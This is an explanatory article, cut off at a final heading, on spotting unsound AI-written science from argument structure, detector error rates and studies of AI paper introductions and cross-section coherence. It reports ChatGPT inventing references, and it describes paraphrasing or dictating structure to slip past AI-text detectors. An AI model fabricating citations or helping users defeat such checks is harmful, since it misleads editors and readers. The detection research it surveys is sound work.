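# Identifying unreliable AI-generated scientific and technical reasoning from its argumentative features

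## What a scientific argument consists of and how it can be checked

AI systems now write scientific papers, proofs and technical answers so fluently that readers can tell little from the wording about whether the reasoning is sound. Readers can instead examine a text's argumentative features, such as the order of its steps, the support for its claims and its treatment of objections, as distinct from features of wording like vocabulary and punctuation. Argumentative features might help readers find bad reasoning or identify machine authors, two tasks that discussions of AI-written science often treat as one.

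Some editors think they can already recognize AI-generated papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, worked with a team in 2025 to evaluate about 500 submissions to the journal *Accountability in Research*. He says in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* (February 2026) that a fraction of them were obviously AI-generated, and that editors now have "a good nose" for such papers because they can be very incoherent. The signs he mentions include heavy use of the em dash, abrupt logical jumps and disjointed text.

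This is thin evidence. The list mixes a punctuation habit with faults of reasoning, and an editor who spots clumsy AI-written texts never learns how many smoother ones he mistook for human work. Still, "abrupt logical jump" could become a test if one can say what is missing where the jump occurs.

### Claim, evidence and warrant

The usual vocabulary for the parts of an argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In an invented example, a laboratory grows 60 cultures of the same yeast and measures the amount of a certain protein and the speed of growth in each. The cultures with more of the protein grow faster, and the researchers conclude that the protein speeds up growth.

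That conclusion is the claim, and the 60 pairs of measurements are the evidence, which Toulmin called the datum. The argument also needs a warrant, a general rule that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim. Here the warrant would be something like "when a protein and the growth rate rise together in otherwise similar cultures, the protein generally promotes growth". Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Toulmin's description of warrants as "general, hypothetical statements, which can act as bridges".

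Toulmin added three more parts. Backing is the reason to trust the warrant, for example earlier experiments in which such correlations turned out to be causal. A qualifier, such as "probably", indicates how strong the step from evidence to conclusion is. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the warrant would not apply, such as a difference in temperature between the cultures. If the researchers show that all 60 cultures were at the same temperature, they rule out one way the conclusion could be false, but they don't supply evidence that the protein speeds up growth.

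An abrupt logical jump is a step from evidence to claim whose warrant the reader can neither find in the text nor supply. The second condition matters because competent authors routinely leave warrants out. A yeast biologist, for example, may need no reminder of what a growth curve shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes the usual remedy, a principle of charity, in which the reader supplies the weakest premise that would connect the evidence to the claim and then asks whether that premise is acceptable. A missing warrant is therefore only a reason to question the step, and answering that question takes knowledge of the field.

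Toulmin also held that standards of good argument differ between fields. A mathematical proof allows no exceptions if its steps are valid, whereas the yeast argument is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion could be wrong even if every measurement in it is correct. A check that suits one may therefore be useless for the other.

### Argument schemes and critical questions

Toulmin's model shows where to look in an argument but not what usually goes wrong there, a problem the philosopher Douglas Walton worked on. He collected argument schemes, which are recurring patterns of reasoning such as the appeal to an expert or the argument from analogy, and paired each with critical questions that expose its typical weaknesses. For an appeal to an expert, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right domain and whether other experts agree. The compendium he published with Chris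 Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 contains 96 schemes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The yeast study fits a scheme that Walton named the argument from correlation to cause. *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication* (Demollin, 2021) proposes eight critical questions for this scheme. Three of them are enough to show the method.

- Could the correlation be due to chance? With 60 cultures from a single batch it might be. Growing a second batch and finding the same pattern would make that less likely.
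- Could a third factor explain both measurements? Suppose the cultures stood on two shelves and the upper shelf was warmer. Warmth could raise both the protein level and the growth rate. Comparing cultures within one shelf would test this.
- Could the causation run the other way? Fast-growing cells may make more of the protein because they are growing. To find out, the researchers would have to change the amount of protein themselves and see whether growth follows.

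An unanswered question does not make the argument fallacious. Demollin reports Walton's view that such an argument can still be reasonable if further investigation could supply the answers. Until then, the unanswered questions indicate how much the authors may claim.

They also differ in whether a reader can check them from the text. A reader can see whether the researchers mention the shelves, but nobody can tell from the text whether the shelves really had the same temperature, however carefully the researchers write about it.

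Language models can now do part of this work. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition on generating critical questions, a model receives an argument, its schemes and their template questions, and writes questions specific to that argument. A second prompt tells the model to act as a strict, sceptical judge and pick the best three. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the decisions of AI agents, scores the answers by dividing the number of critical questions answered by the number that apply. If the yeast researchers dealt only with chance, they would score one out of three on the questions above. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses a stricter procedure, in which evaluators put the questions to an AI model and score its replies, but it covers moral reasoning, not science.

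A score of this kind can reward an author for answering every question, even with made-up answers. The design in *TRACE* partly guards against this by using formal tests where they exist, but most questions in the catalogue have none. Argument mining, the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the links between them, has a similar weakness. Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICS*, a project on science education, write that current methods are insensitive to the factual content of scientific arguments. For example, a program could produce a neat map of the yeast argument even if every number in it were invented.

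### Provenance and soundness

Provenance is whether a text or its ideas came from a human or an AI. Soundness is whether a work's methods, results and conclusions support its claims. Human and AI work can each be sound or unsound. Logicians use "sound" more narrowly, for a valid argument with true premises, a standard that few laboratory studies could meet. Researchers have also built a formal model of the research logic that leads from methods to findings.

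Both human cases can come from a single study, as in an example Demollin analyses. In 2017 Christian Montag and colleagues tracked 62 people's Facebook use on their phones and compared it with the size of the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. People who checked Facebook more often had a smaller nucleus accumbens. The researchers wrote that their design could not show which caused the other. A news site then ran the story under the headline "Facebook addiction causes decrease in brain's grey matter", making a causal claim that the researchers had said their study could not support.

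In *AI vs. Human*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write an encyclopedia entry on natural language generation. The entry was fluent and coherent but unsound, because two of its four references contained errors and the other two did not exist.

| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Human | A study that reports a link between Facebook use and brain structure and leaves the cause open | A news story that turns the same link into cause and effect |
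| AI | A machine-written proof that passes a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step | A fluent encyclopedia entry with two invented references |

A detector of AI authorship identifies a paper's row in this table, but checking whether the paper is sound means identifying its column. In a hypothetical example, a journal receives 50 papers by humans, 10 of them unsound, and 50 by AI, 20 of them unsound. A detector that never errs about authorship flags all 50 AI papers. It catches 20 of the 30 unsound papers, misses the 10 by humans, and wrongly flags 30 of the 70 sound papers.

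Authorship was a useful hint here, since the AI papers were unsound twice as often, and an overworked editor may want the hint. But its value depends entirely on that ratio, which changes with every generation of models. Using it also most hurts people who did the research themselves and used AI for the English, and there are many of them. In a *Nature* survey of 5,000 academics that Undark cites, 28 percent had used AI to edit their research articles.

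### How prose detectors work

Most tools that editors can buy or download are prose detectors, which use wording and word statistics to classify a text as written by an AI or not. Some are trained classifiers, programs that learn from many texts labelled "human" or "AI" which patterns of words go with which label.

Another family of detection methods uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model assigns a probability to each word, given the words around it. The perplexity of a text of N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N is the exponential of −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N). If every word had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so their texts tend to have low perplexity. Ma and colleagues labelled any scientific abstract with a perplexity below 2.6 as AI-written. This rule caught 94.9 percent of about 2,500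 AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of about as many human ones. They chose the cutoff after seeing how the scores were distributed, so these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy.

Paraphrasing weakens AI-text detectors because it changes the features they measure but not the argument. Replacing "the results show" with a less common phrase, for example, raises the perplexity but leaves the claim, evidence and warrant the same. The effect depends on whether a human or an AI wrote the original text. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) compared 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) with three other versions of each: one that an AI wrote directly, one in which an AI rewrote the human text, and one in which an AI rewrote its own text. They set each detector to flag about 1 percent of the human originals. The two best detectors caught 91 and 94 percent of the direct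 AI texts, and still caught 78 and 83 percent after the AI had rewritten its own work. They flagged only 31 and 15 percent of the human texts that an AI had rewritten.

Whether that last result is a failure depends on what an editor wants to know. An editor asking whether a machine chose the words will think the detectors missed most cases, while one asking whether a person had the ideas will count every flag as a false accusation. Wording cannot show who had the ideas, which is why there are attempts such as IdeaLens to recognise AI-generated ideas after the wording is gone.

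In 2023, Ma and colleagues had already measured features of argument as well as style. They measured how similar the sentences of an abstract were to each other (coherence) and to the title (consistency), and used a classifier to estimate self-contradiction and redundancy, which they called "argument logistics". They then tested how well each group of features separated human from AI abstracts. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, style scored 0.86, argument logistics 0.83, and coherence and consistency together 0.48.

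Style best separated the AI abstracts from the human ones, with argument surprisingly close behind, but there are reasons not to make much of this. The classifier had learned its categories from errors in machine-written news, so it may have responded to wording as well as argument. A GPT-3 model wrote each AI abstract from a title alone, with no research to describe. The labels recorded who wrote each abstract, not whether it was sound. In the same work, ChatGPT, which had invented the two references, reviewed a medical AI paper, and the review's praise and criticism were consistent with each other and supported its verdict. Ma and colleagues expected style to differ less as models improved and argument to matter more for detection.

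### Measuring errors

Two numbers describe how a check performs at a given setting. The detection rate is the share of items it should flag that it does flag. If 50 papers are unsound and it flags 40 of them, the rate is 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 200 sound papers, the rate is 5 percent. "Acceptable" means human-written in a test of provenance and sound in a test of soundness, and little can be inferred about the rates in one test from the rates in the other. The flawless authorship detector at the imaginary journal has a detection rate of 100 percent and a false positive rate of zero, but when it is used as a test of soundness, its detection rate is 67 percent and its false positive rate is 43 percent.

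Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much alone, since a check that flags every paper has a perfect detection rate. Even together they can mislead when unsound papers are rare. Among 10,000 papers of which 200 are unsound, a check with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent flags 180 unsound papers and 490 sound ones, so nearly three in four flagged papers are sound.

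Many detectors return a score, and the two rates then depend on the cutoff. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the need to choose one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) defines it as the probability that the detector ranks a machine text above a human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose four human texts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and two AI texts score 0.15 and 0.9. The AI text scores higher in five of the eight possible pairs of one AI and one human text, so the AUROC is 0.625.

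A detector's AUROC can rise while the detector catches fewer AI texts at a strict cutoff. Suppose that paraphrasing moves the two AI texts to 0.5 and 0.6. Each now outranks three of the four human texts, and the AUROC rises to 0.75. But an editor who refuses to accuse any human has to set the cutoff above 0.7. That cutoff caught one of the two AI texts before the paraphrasing and now catches neither. When Shill and Nandi tested nine real detectors on texts that had been run through a paraphrasing program once, AUROC rose for five, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a cutoff that flags 1 percent of human texts.

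Pairwise accuracy is the share of matched pairs, such as a paper and a copy with a planted flaw, in which a check picks the right member. A check that is right on 15 of 20 pairs scores 75 percent, and random guessing averages 50 percent. Choosing within a pair is easier than judging a paper by itself, because the sound version is there for comparison. For example, an automated reviewer, an AI system that reviews and scores papers, might give every sound paper 7.1 and its flawed copy 7.0. Its pairwise accuracy would be 100 percent, but a journal that accepted every paper scoring above 6 would accept the flawed copies along with the sound papers.

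## The order of argumentative steps in AI-written introductions

Paraphrasing changes the style of a text but not its argument, so if AI systems and people order their arguments differently, the difference might remain afterwards. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) found such a difference in the introductions of research articles. A reader who knew about it could usually tell which introductions an AI had written.

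### The CARS model

The linguist John Swales's Create a Research Space (CARS) model divides an introduction into moves, stretches of text that each serve one purpose in the argument. In Move 1, the writer establishes a territory by showing that a topic matters and what is known about it. In Move 2, the writer establishes a niche in that territory, often by pointing out a gap in earlier research. In Move 3, the writer occupies the niche with the present study. The metaphor comes from ecology, and in the textbook passage *Introductions to RA by Swales*, Swales compares writers competing for acceptance to plants competing for light and space.

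Each move consists of smaller steps. An introduction to the invented yeast study might run as follows.

| Sentence | Move | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Brewers and biologists both need to know what limits the growth of yeast. | 1 | Claiming centrality |
| Fast-growing cells generally differ from slow ones in many of their proteins. | 1 | Topic generalization |
| Two earlier studies linked one of these proteins to fast growth in wild strains. | 1 | Reviewing previous research |
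| Neither study compared cultures of a single strain. | 2 | Indicating a gap |
| We measured the protein and the growth rate in 60 cultures of one strain. | 3 | Announcing present research |
| Cultures with more of the protein grew faster. | 3 | Announcing principal findings |

Sadallah and colleagues used four other steps, for a total of ten. In Move 2, a writer can also raise a question or continue a tradition. In Move 3, a writer can also outline a purpose or describe the paper's structure. Swales had an eleventh step, disputing an earlier claim, but it hardly ever occurred in Sadallah and colleagues' material.

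According to Swales, most writers use the three moves "in the order given". Writers have more freedom within a move. UMass' *creating research space*, a guide for student writers, joins the steps of Move 1 with "and/or". Published authors vary the structure even more. For example, a yeast researcher might begin with one earlier study, generalize from it, review a second and go straight to her own measurements without mentioning any gap.

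Researchers were labelling sentences in papers by function long before anyone wanted to detect AI writing. *Summarizing Scientific Articles* (Teufel and Moens, 2002) drew on Swales for argumentative zoning, which labels each sentence in a paper as one of seven types, such as the paper's aim, general background, or contrast with other work. Teufel and Moens wanted better automatic summaries, and a sentence describing a method should be treated differently if the paper goes on to criticize that method. Their three trained annotators agreed on 87 percent of the labels, but agreed less well on which sentences criticized other work or built on it.

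*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) explains that zones capture how an article is organized, but that finding its claims and the evidence for them takes more specialized labels. CARS moves have the same limitation.

### 608 introductions to 76 papers

Sadallah and colleagues started from 76 published applied linguistics papers whose introductions experts had already labelled. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.5, which they call ChatGPT) each wrote two new introductions for every paper, making 608. The models received the rest of the paper, a target length, and the works cited in the original introduction, with abstracts for about 72 percent of them.

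Earlier comparisons gave the AI much less material. *An Analysis of Rhetorical Structures in English Language Teaching Research Article Introduction* (Loonlawan, 2024) compared 14 introductions that ChatGPT-4o wrote from titles with 14 human ones, and found that ChatGPT overused Move 2. *A Genre-Based Comparison of Chat-GPT-Generated Abstracts Versus Human-Authored Abstracts* (El-Dakhs, Afzaal and Siyanova-Chanturia, 2026) examined 320 abstracts and found that ChatGPT combined moves in fewer ways than humans did. Such results are hard to interpret when the model has no research to write about, whereas a model given the whole study at least has material to select from.

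The two introductions to each paper came from different prompts. The basic prompt contained only a request for an introduction. The guided prompt also included the CARS definitions, an instruction to plan the moves before writing, and a note that moves could recur and appear in any order.

Labelling every introduction by hand would have taken too long, so GPT-5.5 divided the human and AI introductions into segments and labelled each one. To validate its labels, the researchers had two graduate students label 32 of the human introductions, 16 each, and compared the students' and GPT-5.5's labels with the experts'. GPT-5.5 assigned sentences to the right move with an accuracy of 0.901, against 0.911 for the students. On the ten steps, its accuracy was 0.694, against 0.752. It fell furthest behind the students on claims of centrality, where its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken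 labels, was 0.46, against 0.70.

That weakness matters because some of the main results concern claims of centrality. The validation also covered only human text. The researchers argue that using the same annotator for human and AI text removes the annotator as a source of bias, but this holds only if it is equally accurate on both. If it made more random errors on human text, human introductions would look more varied than they are.

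### More uniform, and more complete

The table compares the human introductions with the eight AI sets of 76 introductions each. The sequence column gives the share of introductions that contain the set's most common run of three steps, and the last column gives the number of different orders of moves in each set.

| Source | Moves 1 / 2 / 3, % of segments | Most common sequence, % | Return to an earlier move, % | Different move orders |
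|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 59.5 / 16.0 / 24.5 | 25 | 66 | 36 |
| ChatGPT, basic | 70.1 / 14.6 / 15.3 | 57 | 70 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, guided | 62.9 / 17.9 / 19.2 | 61 | 63 | 9 |
| Claude, basic | 57.5 / 19.9 / 22.6 | 33 | 74 | 24 |
| Claude, guided | 51.1 / 22.8 / 26.1 | 42 | 51 | 11 |
| Gemma, basic | 60.6 / 21.1 / 18.3 | 37 | 67 | 14 |
| Gemma, guided | 46.8 / 22.1 / 31.1 | 37 | 50 | 8 |
| Qwen, basic | 54.4 / 22.3 / 23.2 | 36 | 95 | 35 |
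| Qwen, guided | 48.3 / 26.6 / 25.1 | 34 | 87 | 25 |

Seven of the eight AI sets have a larger share of segments in Move 2 than the human-written introductions do. The exception is ChatGPT under the basic prompt, where 70 percent of segments are in Move 1, which establishes the territory.

The most common sequence among human authors, found in a quarter of their introductions, is to review research, generalize and then review more research. ChatGPT's most common sequence under the basic prompt, found in 57 percent of its introductions, is to claim centrality, generalize and then review research, as in the first three sentences about yeast. Human authors open with earlier research in 32 percent of papers, while the models do so in at most 12 percent. None of the 608 AI introductions opens with Move 3.

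The models nearly always include all three moves, whereas 28 percent of the human introductions omit one entirely. When an original established no niche, stated no explicit gap or made no claim of centrality, at least 86 percent of the AI versions added the missing part. Length does not explain the difference, because Gemma's introductions were shorter than the human ones but used more kinds of steps.

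The guided prompt reduced the number of different move orders for all four models, to only eight for Gemma, although it was supposed to free them from a fixed order. Sadallah and colleagues suggest that the models follow the order in which the prompt lists the moves. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test this.

Qwen doesn't fit the general pattern well. Under the basic prompt, it used 35 different move orders, almost as many as the human authors, and it was unusual in returning to an earlier move in 95 percent of its introductions. A detector that checked only for rigid order would miss Qwen's introductions.

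The researchers also measured how closely each AI introduction followed the order of steps in the original. Their edit similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of steps into the other, and L is the length of the longer sequence. For example, the yeast introduction has six steps, while the freer version has only a review, a generalization, another review and an announcement of the research. Three edits turn the first into the second, namely replacing the claim of centrality with a review, deleting the gap and deleting the findings. The similarity is therefore 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

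No set of AI introductions averaged above 0.43 on this measure, and the researchers conclude that even the closest model reproduced well under half of the original order. But human introductions to different papers average only 0.33 when compared with each other. Nobody had a second person write an introduction to the same paper, so another linguist might also have scored about 0.43.

### The blind test

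To test whether a person can use these differences, a student from outside the project judged 120 introductions one at a time. Sixty were originals, and 60 were Claude's versions for the same papers. The student did not know the proportions or that the texts came in pairs, but had read the CARS guidelines and a summary of how human and AI introductions differed in the study.

The student classified 108 introductions correctly, or 90 percent. The student mistook six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI ones, for a detection rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent.

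The student caught all 30 introductions written with the guided prompt but only 24 of the 30 written with the basic one. The basic-prompt result is probably closer to what an editor would see, since few authors paste Swales' definitions into a prompt. If a journal received 1,000 introductions, 100 of them written by AI with a basic prompt, a reader with the student's error rates on basic prompts would catch 80 of those and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 human ones, so more than half of the flagged introductions would be human-written. The test included only 60 human introductions, so the real false positive rate could easily be 5 or 20 percent rather than 10.

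The student could cite more than one reason for each decision, and cited the structure of the argument for 118 of the 120 texts and the writing style for 15. The student reported mentally dividing the introductions into moves and paying attention to their order and to returns to earlier moves. Coloured highlights marked the moves in half of the texts but made no difference, as the student judged 54 of 60 texts correctly both with and without them.

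The test can't establish Sadallah and colleagues' conclusion that the accuracy comes from structure and not from the writing. The student had just read which structural differences to look for and reported looking for them, but could also see the wording and may have been influenced by it without noticing. The plain order of moves 1, 2, 3 also can't explain the student's success with the basic introductions, because only 13 percent of them followed it, about the same as the originals' 15 percent. The student may have relied on the opening, the completeness or the phrasing. Showing a second reader only the sequence of labels would help to determine whether structure is enough.

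The summary also described the same collection of papers that the test texts came from, so it gave the student information specific to this test. We don't know how well a student would do on new papers or on another model's introductions.

### Why order says little about soundness

Each pair of introductions in the study presents the same research, so any flaw in the methods is common to both versions. The comparison therefore cannot link the order of steps to whether the research is sound. The researchers claim no such link, and they note that CARS does not analyse claims, evidence and warrants.

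The yeast introduction in the table follows the textbook order exactly, and it would read the same whether or not one shelf had been warmer than the other. The freer version, which states no gap, could introduce a much more careful experiment. An editor who treated conventional order as a warning sign would also penalize people for following advice on how to write introductions. Teachers of academic English use the CARS model with students, and developers have built programs that give novice writers feedback on their moves.

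Experienced authors may be less likely to follow the CARS model too rigidly. Sadallah and colleagues had an expert examine four papers whose authors evidently knew the model or a similar analysis, and none of the papers followed the standard order. Four papers are too few to show much, and students who have just learned the model may apply it more literally.

The added gaps deserve more suspicion than the order does. In 32 of the original introductions, the authors stated no explicit gap, and the models usually added one. The models had the paper itself and the works cited in its introduction, about 14 on average and often only as abstracts. That material is not enough to establish whether someone else has already filled the gap. The study did not check whether the added gaps were real. To check the one in the yeast introduction, a reader would have to look up which strains the two earlier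 studies used, and a search for other studies would be wise too.

### Other fields and other prompts

The human figures come from applied linguistics alone, and they may not hold even throughout that field. Sadallah and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Ismet Ozturk, who found "different and almost unrelated" structures in two of its subfields. The share of human introductions that returned to an earlier move also varied by journal. It was 75 percent in the most prestigious quarter of the journals and 55 percent in the third quarter. A detector built on these papers might mistake human-written chemistry introductions for AI text because they follow the conventions of a different field. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many proposed markers of AI text depend strongly on the model and the kind of text. It studied linguistic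 markers rather than moves, but there is no obvious reason why moves should be more stable.

An introduction is meant to show why the study is needed. Most of the evidence comes later, in sections that the CARS model does not describe. The IdeaLens work on AI-generated ideas, a different kind of text, found that discourse roles gave only a weak signal by themselves.

Asking for varied order in the prompt would probably not remove the signal. The guided prompt already allowed any order, yet the signal became stronger, and *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that prompts for variety only slightly loosened the fixed pattern of AI debate essays. Rewriting the finished text may not be much more effective. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), which analyses how clauses relate to each other, reports that the underlying AI structure persists after "humanizing", and that human structure persists after an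 AI has polished the text.

The study did not test an obvious countermeasure, which is to demand a particular order from the model rather than allow any order. A user could tell the model to open with two earlier studies, leave out the gap and return to the background at the end, or could copy the sequence of moves from a published paper. If the model obeyed, its introduction would no longer have the standard opening, the full set of moves or the usual order, and the check would then mainly catch authors who had never heard of it.

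## Missing connections between the parts of AI-generated papers

The CARS model covers only the introduction, so it can't show whether the rest of a paper uses its tables or follows up its claims. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts such connections across whole papers. It defines scientific slop as recurring breakdowns in how the reasoning connects across a paper whose parts each look plausible. The counts usually distinguish an AI-generated paper from a human one on a similar topic. However, one of the shallowest counts works best, while the one that comes closest to measuring reasoning hardly distinguishes the papers at all.

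### Six counts

Oh and colleagues use six measures, grouped into structure, argument and artifacts. Each measure is the fraction of items that are faulty, so a higher score is worse. The yeast study can illustrate all six.

The first structural measure, cross-section references, is the share of a paper's sections and labelled tables, figures and equations that no other section refers to. If the yeast paper has five sections, three tables and two figures, and other sections refer to only four of these ten objects, the score is 0.6. A reference to a table doesn't count if it is in the same section as the table. References in an outline at the start of the paper don't count either, because an author can write an outline without using anything from the later sections.

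Macro redundancy is the share of sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section. A program counts a sentence as recycled if at least half of it consists of runs of eight tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) that already occurred in a different section. For example, the abstract and the conclusion of the yeast paper might both contain the sentence "Cultures with more of the protein grew faster than cultures with less of it". The program would count the repeated sentence in the conclusion, but not a thorough paraphrase of it. If 20 of the paper's 200 sentences are recycled, the score is 0.1.

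The argument graph measure applies to the introduction, and concerns whether the groundwork for a claim comes before the claim. A language model first picks out the key claims, which are sentences that assert the superiority of the new work, a limitation of earlier work or a design choice. A second model then looks for the sentence that does most to make each claim predictable. For a claim and a candidate sentence C, it calculates

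log P(token | C, earlier tokens of the claim) − log P(token | earlier tokens of the claim)

for every token of the claim after the first, and takes the average. Oh and colleagues treat the sentence with the highest average as the claim's support, and count a fault if that sentence comes after the claim. Suppose the yeast introduction says "We used cultures of a single strain" and only later explains that strains differ in many genes that affect growth. If the explanation does most to predict the claim, the claim comes too early. One such claim among four gives a score of 0.25.

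Citation isolation is the share of citing sentences in the introduction and related work section that don't connect two earlier works. A sentence passes if it cites two works, names a second one, or links two with a phrase from a fixed list. "An earlier study found the protein in wild strains" is isolated if it has a single citation. It would pass if it continued "whereas a later study found none in laboratory strains", with a citation for that study. It would not pass if it continued "but did not compare cultures of one strain, as we do", because a link to the present paper alone doesn't count. The measure can therefore classify a sentence as isolated even if it identifies a gap in earlier research (Swales' Move 2), and it passes any sentence that ends with two unexplained citations. If nine of the yeast paper's twelve citing sentences are isolated, the score is 0.75.

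The artifact measures concern diagrams and examples. For figure exposition, a vision model transcribes the diagram that explains the method. The score is the share of six kinds of content found in the diagram that Oh and colleagues think belong in the text instead: a key to the notation, a comparison with another approach, experimental details, marks of approval or disapproval, a box with the paper's thesis, and numbered stages. A diagram of the yeast experiment with a colour key and numbered stages would score 2/6, or 0.33, even though many readers like numbered stages.

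Evidence gap applies to papers with a table of results. It equals 1 if neither the paper nor its appendix shows a concrete input, output or case, and 0 otherwise. For example, the yeast paper scores 1 if it reports averages but never shows the growth of any one culture.

The overall score is the average of the three groups, each of which is the average of its two measures:

S = ⅓ × [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₃ + s₄)/2 + (s₅ + s₆)/2]

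The averages leave out any measure that doesn't apply to a paper, for instance because the paper has no diagram. The yeast paper's groups score 0.35, 0.5 and 0.67, for a total of 0.51. Adding one example culture to the appendix would lower the total to 0.34, a large improvement for one added example. A warmer upper shelf could overturn the paper's conclusion but would not change any of the six scores.

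### 390 pairs of papers

To test the measures, Oh and colleagues built SciSlopBench, a collection of 390 AI-generated papers, each paired with a human-written one. They took 143 of the AI papers from FARS, a system that comes up with a hypothesis in AI research, runs the experiments and writes the paper without human help (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). The other 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as lead authors. Many of those were joint work between humans and AI. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that only 23.3 percent of submissions came with a declaration that AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage.

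For each AI paper, Oh and colleagues looked for a human paper that addressed the same research problem and made the same type of contribution, such as a new method or dataset. Every human paper they chose had been accepted to the main track of a top venue. To make sure humans had written the papers, they used only those first posted in 2024 or earlier, or 2026 submissions in which Pangram, a commercial prose detector, attributed at most 5 percent of the text to AI. For 62 of the conference papers, many on subjects like physics and medicine, no human paper met all these conditions, so they used the closest one they could find.

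| Measure | Pairwise accuracy | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | 0.905 | 0.895 | 64.8% |
| Figure exposition | 0.809 | 0.786 | 36.4% |
| Citation isolation | 0.793 | 0.782 | 44.4% |
| Evidence gap | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0% |
| Macro redundancy | 0.723 | 0.727 | 46.7% |
| Argument graph | 0.586 | 0.584 | 15.9% |
| All six combined | 0.859 | 0.854 | 27.2% |
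| Binoculars, a prose detector | 0.687 | 0.683 | 23.8% |
| CycleReviewer, an automated reviewer | 0.685 | 0.689 | 5.4% |

The combined score picks out the AI paper in about 86 of 100 pairs. Binoculars, the best of the three prose detectors tested, compares how predictable a text is to two language models and picks it out in 69. So does CycleReviewer, a model trained on real peer reviews and the better of the two automated reviewers.

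Better prose detectors than Binoculars exist. In a different test, on scientific prose by recent AI models, *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 87 percent of the AI texts at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and that the paper's own detector caught 93 percent. Oh and colleagues could hardly have included Pangram in their comparison, since they had used it to choose some of the human papers. Still, the figure of 0.687 shows the limits of Binoculars, a fairly old method, and is little evidence of how well AI text can be detected from its wording.

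The combined score also does worse than cross-section references alone. The difference is large at the strict cutoff, where four of the six measures each detect more AI papers alone than all six do combined. The evidence gap is probably part of the reason. It has only two values, and more than 5 percent of the human papers must also lack an example, because otherwise an editor could flag every paper without one and stay within the permitted false positive rate. The gap adds at least a sixth of a point to the combined score of each of those human papers, which may push it above many AI papers.

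FARS drafts its papers section by section, which might explain why the sections seldom refer to one another and why cross-section references work so well as a measure. If so, the measure partly detects a way of drafting, and a system that finished by rereading the whole paper might not show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues also write that, before drafting, FARS plans which experiments support each central claim. A claim may therefore have support even where no sentence points to the right table.

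Another possible explanation is that the programs processed the two kinds of paper differently. Oh and colleagues had the LaTeX source of every human paper, in which each reference is an explicit command. For 229 of the AI papers, they had to reconstruct the structure from a PDF, and any reference the program failed to recover would count as missing. They checked the procedure on 18 papers available in both forms, and it recovered a median of 20 headings, compared with 21 in the source. But headings are probably easier to recover than references in running text. The main results combine both sets of AI papers. Separate results for the 143 FARS pairs, where both papers come from source files, would show how much this matters.

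### The measure closest to reasoning

The argument graph is the only one of the six that compares a claim with its support. It identifies the AI paper in 59% of the 390 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With that many pairs, the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to be useful.

One possible reason is that predictability is a poor measure of support, because one sentence can make another predictable just by sharing its vocabulary. Another is that an introduction contains few key claims, so the order of two sentences can change the score considerably. In one case that Oh and colleagues discuss, the original introduction scores 0.33 and two alternative revisions score 0.17 and 0, which would fit six claims each worth a sixth of the total. A third possible reason is that putting a claim before its support isn't necessarily a fault, since many good writers state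 their conclusion first and then argue for it.

It may also be that AI systems put their arguments in a sensible order about as often as people do. The test can't show whether this is true or the measure is too crude to detect a difference.

The stronger measures detect whether a connection exists, but not whether it is correct. Bianchi and colleagues mention a submission to Agents4Science in which the text gave an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.0148 and a table gave 0.005. An AI reviewer flagged the contradiction. Under the rule for cross-section references, a sentence in the discussion that pointed to this table would improve the paper's score, even if it repeated the wrong number. Citation isolation doesn't measure whether the cited works exist or support the sentence. Oh and colleagues leave it to future work to examine how a study's question, methods and evidence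 support its conclusions as a whole.

Still, others had noticed similar faults before anyone counted them. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a test of an early system for automated research, found redundant text and missing sections in the system's papers, which its automated reviewer missed. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes suspected AI-generated surveys with disordered outlines and reference lists that look as if they came from keyword matching. So the faults aren't limited to FARS and one conference, although they may well be more or less common elsewhere.

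### What a flag would mean to an editor

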